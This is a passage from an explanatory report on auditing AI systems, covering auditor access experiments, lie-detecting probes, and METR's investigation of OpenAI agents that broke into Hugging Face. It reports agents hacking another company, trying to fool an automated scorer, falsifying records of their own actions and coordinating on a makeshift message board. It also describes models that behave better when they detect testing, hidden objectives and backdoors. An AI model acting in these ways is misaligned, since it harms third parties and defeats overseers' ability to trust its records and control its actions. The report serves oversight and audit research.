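The EU lists the platforms that must be audited, so its coverage is clearer than New York's, but its audits often lack a clear statistic like the one New York requires. The EU's approach would be hard to copy in full, because a regulator can list a couple of dozen giant platforms much more easily than every employer that uses scoring software. But New York could require each large employer to file a short statement saying whether it uses such software and how much weight it gives the output. The city could then investigate false statements, whereas it can't investigate an employer's silence. Gerchick and colleagues propose a public register of audits, which would also stop employers from quietly replacing or deleting old results.

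Standards will be harder to write for platform audits than for hiring audits. A measure like the impact ratio works because hiring software makes the same kind of decision about each applicant, but there is no agreed unit for the harm a recommendation system does to an election. Where no such unit exists, regulators could at least set the benchmarks themselves or require auditors to justify the ones they accept.

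The two laws also differ in the consequences of a bad result. A platform that receives a negative opinion must respond publicly to the auditor's recommendations and may be fined for the underlying breach. A New York employer complies with Local Law 144 even with a low impact ratio, such as 0.6, if it posts the result on time and gives the proper notices.

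## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

Auditors of large European platforms can see far more than auditors of New York hiring tools. How much this matters depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in general in 2024, and a few experiments provide evidence on parts of their argument.

### Why queries may not be enough

A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor who can only send queries has to guess which ones will expose faults. The auditor can prove that a fault exists by triggering it, but can't rule one out with any finite number of queries without further assumptions. Queries are unreliable for finding *backdoors*, for instance, which make a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger.

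An auditor who can only query a system also can't tell which part of it produced a response. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the model may have refused or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. And a company that knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The auditors of pymetrics guarded against this by not revealing their tests in advance.

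An auditor with white-box access can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a failure. This reveals failures that people would rarely find by guessing, including some triggered by prompts that look like gibberish. The auditor doesn't always need the target's own weights. Researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. An auditor who can retrain a model can also check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it.

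Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. The auditor can use queries to compare the answers it gives to self-declared conservatives and liberals. Access to the activations also lets the auditor check whether anything inside the model distinguishes the two kinds of user. Finding no such distinction would be stronger evidence against pandering than matching answers. But a capable model's activations probably do distinguish them, so the auditor would still have to find out whether this affects the answers.

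The paper reviews techniques and does not compare finished audits. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for their developers and would benefit from deeper access.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers made a more direct comparison with an *auditing game*, in which teams searched a language model for a deliberately hidden objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, recount that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to API queries did not. Only one team was limited to the API, so skill or luck could explain part of the difference. The comparison also can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because teams had either both or neither. If the data mattered more, a company could help auditors a good deal by sharing it, without exposing its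 weights.

### A method for comparing resources

Goyal and colleagues point out that the debate about access neglects two other things an auditor needs, data and computing power. They varied all three in simulated audits, where a small neural network called a *probe* does the auditor's job. It takes in information from the audited model and returns a verdict. The method has seven steps:

1. Choose what the audit should measure.
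2. Choose how to score the auditor, for example by the average error of its estimates.
3. Design a probe and train it on examples with known answers.
4. Decide which resources to vary.
5. Train and test a probe with every combination of those resources.
6. Repeat this with different probe designs and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Draw lines through the combinations that score equally well, like contour lines on a map.

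The lines show how much of one resource can substitute for another. If an auditor with many queries and no access to the internals does as well as one with few queries and full access, a company that wants to keep its internals private could offer more queries instead. If the score stays the same however much of a resource the auditor gets, providing more of it doesn't help.

At the lowest level of access in these experiments, the auditor saw only the model's final answer. The next level added the raw score or the probabilities behind the answer, and further levels added the model's inner layers one at a time, working back from the output. The number of queries represented the amount of data, and the size of the probe represented computing power.

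| Task | Models audited | Queries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Average error |
| Spot manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | AUC |
| Spot lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 replies per model | AUC |

The AUC is the measure from the sepsis studies, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

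### Fairness gaps and the number of queries

The first task was to estimate the *demographic parity gap*, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

demographic parity gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

For yes-or-no decisions, the gap is the difference between the two groups' selection rates. A tool that selects 50% of men and 30% of women has a gap of 20 percentage points and, by New York's formula, an impact ratio of 0.6. A tool that selects 5% of men and 3% of women has the same ratio but a gap of only 2 points.

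Each classifier took five inputs, including the person's group. The researchers trained them to have a wide range of gaps. More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, at least for medium and large probes. Larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and deeper access by only 1 to 3.

It makes sense that access added so little, because the gap is a fact about the model's outputs. An auditor who has enough outputs can calculate it without looking inside, and ordinary sampling theory gives the number needed. Suppose a tool selects about half of each group, and the auditor submits *n* randomly chosen cases from each. The 95% margin of error on the gap is then:

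margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n + 0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 1.96 × √(0.5 / n)

The margin of error for the difference in selection rates is about 14 percentage points with 100 cases per group and about 3 with 2,500. A tool that selects 50% of men and 40% of women exactly meets the four-fifths threshold, yet an auditor who tested 100 of each could not rule out that the tool treats them equally. Testing 2,500 of each would make the gap clear. The auditor needs cases that resemble real applicants, which the employer or the software maker usually holds, but does not need the model's weights.

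The finding about computing power deserves less weight, because the smallest probes' poor scores probably reflect their design more than anything a human auditor would face. A person can subtract one average from another by hand, but the probes had to learn to estimate the gap from examples. With 100 queries, a probe in the main experiment received 5,450 numbers at once, and the smallest probes had layers only one neuron wide.

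### When the company manipulates the answers

Subtracting averages works only if the answers are genuine. In Gujarat, the auditors themselves invented readings. When an auditor sends questions to software through its maker, the maker could also cheat by returning whatever answers make the software look fair. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research showing that an audited party can manipulate the evidence, for instance by biasing a sample in a way that is hard to notice.

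Their second task simulated a company that receives a query but reports the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose a substitute input that resembled the original but flipped the model's answer while leaving its confidence about the same. The probe took the original query and the reported response as input and predicted whether the response came from that query.

With only the yes-or-no answer, the AUC stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the probe's size or how many queries it had. Adding the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and adding the last inner layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it keeps traces of the real input that later layers lose. These gains bring the average AUC to only about 0.69, but that average includes probes trained on a single query per model,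 which did little better than guessing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

How much access the auditor needs also depends on how well the company cheats. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers substituted the nearest input with the opposite answer, without matching the model's confidence. Those inputs were borderline cases with raw scores close to zero, so the auditor could catch almost every swap from the score alone. A more determined company might cheat better than in either version. The simulated company handed over real internal activations from the wrong input, and the study did not test a company that forged activations to match the query. Goyal and colleagues plausibly expect that many layers would be harder to fake than one answer.

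Auditors can also make cheating harder by staying anonymous, because a company can't easily prepare special answers for auditors it doesn't recognise. Deeper access removes this protection, since the company has to arrange it. If the product is on public sale, an auditor with deeper access could also open an ordinary account and compare its answers with those the company supplies.

### Familiar and unfamiliar lies

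The third task used four open-weight language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Each model had judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under a hidden instruction to deceive the user. Under this instruction, for example, Llama claimed that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a traditional food. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

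The table gives the average AUC across the four models for the largest probes.

| Access | 100 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the inner layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Access to one inner layer gave most of the benefit. A probe with that access did better with 100 replies than a probe without it did with 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035. Mistral was an exception, because access to deeper layers kept helping and extra replies could make up for having no access to inner layers. A legal minimum of access based on tests of one model might therefore be wrong for another.

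The researchers then tried the same probes on other kinds of lies. In one set, after a user announced a plan to build a weapon, the model answered a multiple-choice question differently than it had in neutral conditions. In another, the model denied knowing an answer it knew. In a third, it misdescribed its own character. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new kinds.

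For the false answers about weapons, the probes did no better than guessing on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47), and using inner layers gave slightly lower scores than using word probabilities alone. For probes that used inner layers, increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 replies lowered scores on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, although scores improved for some combinations of model and lie.

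The scores probably fell because the probes had partly learned to recognise a model obeying an instruction to deceive. Llama's results fit this explanation, since its scores fell least on the lies about its character, where the hidden instructions could also tell it to lie. An auditor of a deployed chatbot would mostly be looking for lies that nobody had ordered, so 0.67 is probably a better guide than 0.99 to how well these probes could work in practice.

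### How far simulated audits resemble real ones

This method requires full access and known right answers, and a real auditor has neither. For the fairness task, for example, the researchers trained the probes on more than a thousand classifiers whose gaps they had measured, and no auditor of a hiring tool has a collection like that. The published contour plots show the best of 64 runs, while the AUCs for lies in the table above are averages over all the runs.

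The scores are minimum estimates of what an auditor could achieve with given resources, since a better method might get more out of the same access. A weak probe may explain why deeper access sometimes adds little. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with three inner layers, and used synthetic data. The language models were tested with only one type of audit, on benchmark data.

The experiments did not test access to the weights, training data, internal documents or operating logs, and the auditor could not choose new queries in response to earlier answers. Casper and colleagues argue that documents and data are valuable in their own right. An auditor who has read the developer's test results can concentrate on what the developer didn't test, and one who knows how people labelled the training data can look for the biases those people probably had. The method could be extended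 to cover these resources.

### The companies' case for limits

Companies object to deep access mainly because it could expose trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that model internals can reveal both, and that people have used even ordinary API queries to extract training data or train a rival model on the answers.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, sets out the companies' shared position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It says outside assessments can complement internal ones but not replace them, because internal teams know their systems deeply. It also says outsiders should get "only the minimum information necessary" and companies should protect their weights and training data.

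Insiders know more than outsiders, partly because companies tell outsiders less. This is a reason to keep internal testing, but a weak reason to restrict outsiders' access. The Forum itself gives reasons for sharing more. It reports that repeating a developer's tests often reveals subtle but important problems, such as scoring errors or results that change when a prompt is slightly reworded. To repeat the tests, an assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules.

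The word "necessary" also doesn't specify who decides what access is necessary. At present the company usually decides. For example, OpenAI did not let outside investigators query the main model involved in its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

Model theft is the most serious of the objections, since a stolen model can't be recalled. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) assess this risk in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts, including people from AI companies and evaluation organisations. The report rates the risk of theft as high for an evaluator who can read a model's internals and medium for one who can only send queries. It gives the highest overall risk rating to permission to change the internals, because an intruder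 could plant a backdoor or remove safety controls.

These ratings are expert judgements, which the report calls indicative, and it describes some of the threats as hypothetical. Most of its examples don't involve auditors. One concerns a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets. The closest case is from 2023, when Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. An auditor, however, can study a model without taking a copy.

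### Access without handing over the model

Casper and colleagues describe two ways to give auditors access to a model while limiting the risk of leaks. The company can keep the model on its own servers and let auditors run their analyses remotely, perhaps after developing them on a mock version. Or auditors can work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Confidentiality contracts and legal penalties, which already bind financial auditors, would deter AI auditors from disclosing what they learn. They add that employees may be more likely than auditors to leak information, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

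Remote access needs careful design because some calculations that combine weights with activations could let an outsider reconstruct the model, although a small share of the weights may reveal little. Hurel and colleagues recommend protected computing environments that block exports, login credentials that expire automatically, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards.

They also recommend that companies log evaluators' sessions and review patterns in their queries. This would help catch a thief, but it would also show the company what the auditor is testing for, which the company could use to manipulate its answers. A regulator or another neutral body could instead hold the logs and examine them only if it suspects theft.

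Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, argues that queries are becoming less informative for advanced language models. Some models can detect when they are being tested and then behave better. This weakens one of the main arguments *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes for queries, which is that their results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee is reasonable for a face classifier but not for a model that behaves differently in tests than in real use.

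Working with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of the model o3. When the researchers removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another set of tests, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers only needed to read and edit the model's reasoning, which is more access than an ordinary customer has but much less than a copy of the weights would give.

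Apollo Research asks for more than that, including internal activations, the ability to retrain models, and versions with fewer safety restrictions. Activations can reveal what a model doesn't write down. Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model found unstated signs of test awareness in 6.5% of cases and stated ones in 0.8%. But the poor results on unfamiliar lies suggest that an auditor with access to activations may still lack a reliable way to detect lies.

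Apollo Research also proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the company's own testers had, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. This would make the company justify each restriction, and it would spare regulators from having to define "sufficient access", a phrase that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses without a settled meaning. But a company that tested its own model only superficially would then have to give outsiders very little access, so the rule would also need to set a minimum level of access.

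## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI realised about a week later that its own agents were responsible. It then let three outside researchers study what the agents had done. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The third, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR.

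The agents were part of an internal test. About 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The case is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI's products behave with customers. It is relevant to audits because the investigators published the terms of their investigation in unusual detail, so readers can compare what OpenAI allowed with what the investigators found.

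### The terms

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, lists the terms of the investigation. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan was two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after their drafts raised questions about the data.

OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question, the answer to which could put part of the blame on the test's outside designers. The agreement did not cover how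 the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes would help.

METR took no fee but used about $400,000 in free API credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. OpenAI was also writing its own report, partly informed by the investigators' work, and they did not see that report before publication.

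The investigators could not query the research model. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the test under slightly different conditions to see what changed.

OpenAI calls the investigation a third-party assessment. Under the contract rule, it was closer to a second-party audit because an agreement with OpenAI governed it, even though OpenAI paid no fee.

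### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI had already revealed in early August that its agents had set up an improvised message board. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. OpenAI published its own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on the same day. Its chapter on the break-in describes the actions of individual agents but doesn't give the total number involved, so someone who read only that chapter might think there were just a few.

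The two reports also differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI writes that they were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions online. According to METR, within hours of finding one another the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, but they believed that an automated scorer would disqualify answers obtained the wrong way. In its account, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have just submitted their answers. The difference between the two accounts matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would stop an agent trying to steal them, but not one that already has them and is trying to fool the scorer.

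The reports are hardest to reconcile on tampering with records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had, in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different logs from the ones it gave the investigators. METR could have asked about this if it had seen OpenAI's report before publication. According to both reports, the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

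OpenAI's report covers matters that the outside investigators had no access to under the agreement, and some of them are unflattering. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI also found that the research model's training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind the incident. These admissions are fairly credible because a company has little reason to invent them.

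OpenAI reports that the safeguards in its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. METR thought one of these safeguards, the filters against hacking, would probably have blocked many of the actions, but assessing this was outside its remit. OpenAI also says that the security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings, but OpenAI had hired the firm to assist its lawyers.

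Journalists and bloggers found the outside investigators' account more informative about the agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. METR published a summary of them. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, wrote that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew, while METR's went further than he had thought possible.

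### Too much data for three people

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

The investigators checked the completeness of this collection by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the collection for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in the collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other auditors who can't extract data themselves could use the same method. But OpenAI supplied both the collection and the board messages, so the check was better suited to catching careless selection than deliberate falsification.

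The extra visits changed the results. The investigators learned only on the third one that a term they had taken for a project stage was the name of one of the leading agents. If the work had ended after two days as planned, they would probably have published that mistake, along with findings based on a much smaller sample.

Six days was still very short for reading the transcripts, whose text Semafor compares to about 10,000 novels. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the incident, read most of it. METR reports that Sol made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials and described this in misleading terms, Sol's summary did not make clear that the behavior was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but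 they were not confident that they would have noticed.

METR says that the work would not have been feasible in the time available without AI. Because of the tight schedule, the volume of data and the free credits, the auditors' main tool was a product of the company they were auditing. More time or a model from another company would have reduced this dependence.

### Access as a form of payment

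METR says it was under pressure because its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It acknowledges that these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. In response to OpenAI's comments on the drafts, METR corrected the report and changed its emphasis and tone, but it stands by its substantive claims.

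By refusing a fee, METR removed only one of OpenAI's means of influence. In Gujarat, factories rewarded lenient auditors with more work. An AI company can similarly reward an unpaid auditor by inviting it back, and METR needs such invitations. METR has since published an assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which would be hard to do well without the company's help.

Critics said the terms ruled out real independence. OpenAI had set the limits of the inquiry, could cut text from the report and could decline to invite anyone next time, yet it got credit for an independent investigation. The critics blamed OpenAI more than the investigators, who had done what they could with the access they got. Some wanted a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes whether or not the airline agrees.

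The definition of independence in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) supports the critics. It rules out undue influence from both the developer and the infrastructure supplier, and OpenAI was both.

But an investigation that isn't fully independent can still produce good evidence. METR had reasons to soften its conclusions, so the damaging ones are more credible than they would be from an auditor with a motive to find fault. The doubt is about what METR may have toned down or left out, which readers can't see.

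METR tried to limit that doubt by stating at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. One of the noted cuts concerns how the research model was trained and used. OpenAI disclosed at least part of this in its own report, which says that the company trained the model for persistence and for working with other agents. Other auditors could usefully include a statement like METR's, although readers still have to trust METR about what was important.

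METR thinks the exercise sets an "excellent precedent". OpenAI gave outsiders access while its own inquiry was still going on, showed them unredacted transcripts, and had nine researchers answer their questions at some length. How good the precedent is will depend on whether other companies copy the early access and return visits, or just the power to choose the dates and cut the text.

### Measured against AEF-1

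AEF-1, a standard that Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues wrote for the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. The table applies these conditions, as Adan and colleagues summarise them, to the terms METR published.

| Condition | What the investigators had | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended queries to the model, ideally also its internals | Queries to GPT-5.6 Sol, none to the main model | Not for the main model |
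| Enough computing power to test repeatedly | About $400,000 in credits, with usage limits that OpenAI raised tenfold | Yes |
| Enough time | Six days on the premises | Doubtful |
| Control over scope | Dates set by OpenAI, seven agreed questions | No |
| Control over methods | Their own analysis, but no direct access to OpenAI's data systems | Mostly |
| Control over presentation | OpenAI could remove non-public information | No |
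| Transparent methods | Published terms, data sources, checks and known errors | Yes |

The lack of access to the main model matters less for the questions in scope than it appears from the table. A transcript of the event is better than a new query for finding out what the agents did and how they reasoned. Queries would have helped investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, but the agreement excluded that question.

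The day before it signed the agreement, METR had asked in general terms for more access than it received. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR said such an investigation needs: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data. METR added that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. OpenAI provided the transcripts and interviews but not the main model or the training data, so METR's investigation was the narrower kind.

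Control over presentation would be the easiest condition to fix without exposing trade secrets. A neutral body could have ruled on OpenAI's redactions, as European regulators rule on platforms' objections to sharing data. For example, it could have reviewed OpenAI's decision to allow only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, when METR's private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100.

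### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had worked under different conditions a few months earlier, in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside companies might escape their control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers the period from 16 February to 16 March. According to The Decoder, it documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

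The study had clear advantages over the August investigation. METR could run the models itself and did not have to work during a crisis at one company. With four participants, the study could produce a report without depending on any single company's goodwill.

The companies still controlled much of what the public could read. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR negotiate agreements with them. According to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's announcement, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could use. Any of them could also have refused to take part.

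A study that covers a fixed period also misses whatever happens afterward. By OpenAI's account, its agents began leaving messages for one another in mid-May, two months after the assessment period ended and in the same month METR published the results. METR had no standing right to go back and investigate. The July break-in also did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, as Goyal and colleagues point out, so outsiders had to wait for OpenAI to invite them.

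## American rules of 2026 for auditing frontier AI developers

METR could investigate OpenAI only because OpenAI invited it. In 2026 several American states and the White House tried to make outside audits of frontier AI developers routine. Illinois passed a law requiring them, California passed two laws about the auditors, and six companies promised the White House that each would hire an auditor. A research paper from January, before any of these measures, contained the most detailed plan for such audits.

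### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that private auditors get secure access to a developer's non-public information, check its claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company as well as its products, because a model can do harm before its release. For example, the research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release.

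The paper has nearly 50 authors, who don't necessarily endorse every claim in it. Several work for organisations that assess AI companies or insure against AI risks, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, which would get more work if auditing increased.

The paper sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) according to how much confidence they justify.

| Level | What the auditor sees and does | What the result can support | Status |
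|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Broader conclusions about risks across the company | Near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems and processes | Firmer conclusions about the whole company | Not yet feasible |
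| AAL-4 | Checks enough to expose serious deception | A finding that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. When testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks, an auditor at the lowest level might have to accept the company's word that this is the model customers use and that no stronger one is running inside the company. With more access, the auditor could check those statements against staff interviews, governance records and data on the company's use of computing power. But a dishonest company could falsify the records too, and only an audit at the highest level would reliably detect that. Goyal and colleagues' experiments with manipulated answers give some idea of how hard such detection is.

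Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI, including systems up to a year behind the best. Some outside assessments already reach that level, so they are mostly asking other companies to catch up. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. These companies are the most likely to use powerful models internally, and a test of a single product would miss those models.

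METR's pilot study of four companies already had some features of AAL-2, since it examined internal agents and used non-public evidence. But even a full AAL-2 audit can't rule out serious deception by the company, so it is better at finding honest mistakes than deliberate concealment.

An audit's conclusions can also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. The paper therefore proposes that each finding state its assumptions and expire when those assumptions stop being true. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture. They would monitor fast-changing ones automatically and return after a major release or a serious incident. Under such a rule, METR could have gone back to OpenAI in July without an invitation.

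### Safeguards for independence

An auditor who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to be lenient, and one who has just left the company may end up judging a former team's work. Brundage and colleagues therefore want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they propose standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

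The paper is less definite about who should pay auditors. It calls for "urgently" exploring ways to make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but does not choose one. This omission is significant because the Gujarat trial suggests that how auditors get clients and fees affects what they report. Standard terms would stop a company from demanding a weaker contract, but the company could still hire the auditor with the most lenient reputation.

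Supervising the auditors could make up for some of this. The paper proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", much like the oversight board that Raji and colleagues proposed. The non-profit would have government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. None of the American rules adopted in 2026 creates such a body.

### What each set of rules requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* became law on 6 July 2026. California's governor signed two laws on 9 September. One covers "independent verification organisations", which are auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The other creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The White House accord, signed on 29 September, is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White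 House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

| | Illinois | California | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo an audit | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million | Nobody | Nobody by law, but Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) have promised to |
| Standard | The Act's safety duties, including the company's own published framework | Widely recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | Whether the company's internal controls work |
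| Who selects and pays the auditor | The developer | No rule on selection; the company under audit may pay | The company |
| Guaranteed access | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | None | None reported |
| What becomes public | A summary and a redacted report | Information about auditors, but not their findings | No duty reported |
| Start | 1 January 2028 | Criteria for verification organisations by 1 January 2028; register by 1 January 2029 | Companies to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |

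Virginia is the third state in the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Its law, HB 797, requires a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027. So far Virginia requires no audits and sets no rules for access, payment or publication. The coalition, an advocacy group, commented on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified at the hearings on the California bill.

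In Illinois and under the accord, the developer hires the auditor, so these are second-party audits.

### The Illinois audit

Each large developer in Illinois must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The Act lists ten topics for the framework, such as cybersecurity, the company's own use of its models, and its thresholds for deciding that a model's abilities are dangerous. The Act doesn't set those thresholds. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, which includes following its own framework.

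A developer with a lax framework could pass while one with a stricter framework failed, which gives companies a reason to promise little. Two safeguards partly address this. The framework is public, so critics can point out weak thresholds. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority.

The audit focuses on catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model that nobody is properly supervising, or a model that escapes control. Poor medical advice and unequal error rates would normally be outside the audit, although Brundage and colleagues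 would have audits cover errors that harm users.

The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act, along with other necessary materials. The Act doesn't explicitly mention testing the models or inspecting their internals, so a company and its auditor could disagree about whether "materials" covers these. To protect secrets and security, the company may require the auditor to work on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions lower the risk of leaks, but if the auditor can't keep its evidence, a second team would find the audit hard to check.

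The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the audit's result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must also disclose its conflicts of interest. However, the Act does not require cooling-off periods or prohibit developers from shopping around for auditors. A developer must retain an auditor every year and can apparently replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one each time.

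The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself and must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state also gets a redacted copy. It may be able to obtain an unredacted one, since the Act's rules on public records mention unredacted reports held by officials, but nothing in the Act clearly gives it that right. European regulators, by contrast, receive the full text of platform audits.

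A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the Act covers, while the European Commission can demand 6% of turnover. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. An honest audit report could provide evidence for one, which gives developers another reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

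Illinois avoids New York City's problem of not knowing which employers must have an audit. From January 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. It will be easy to spot any listed company that publishes no audit report in 2028, though the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

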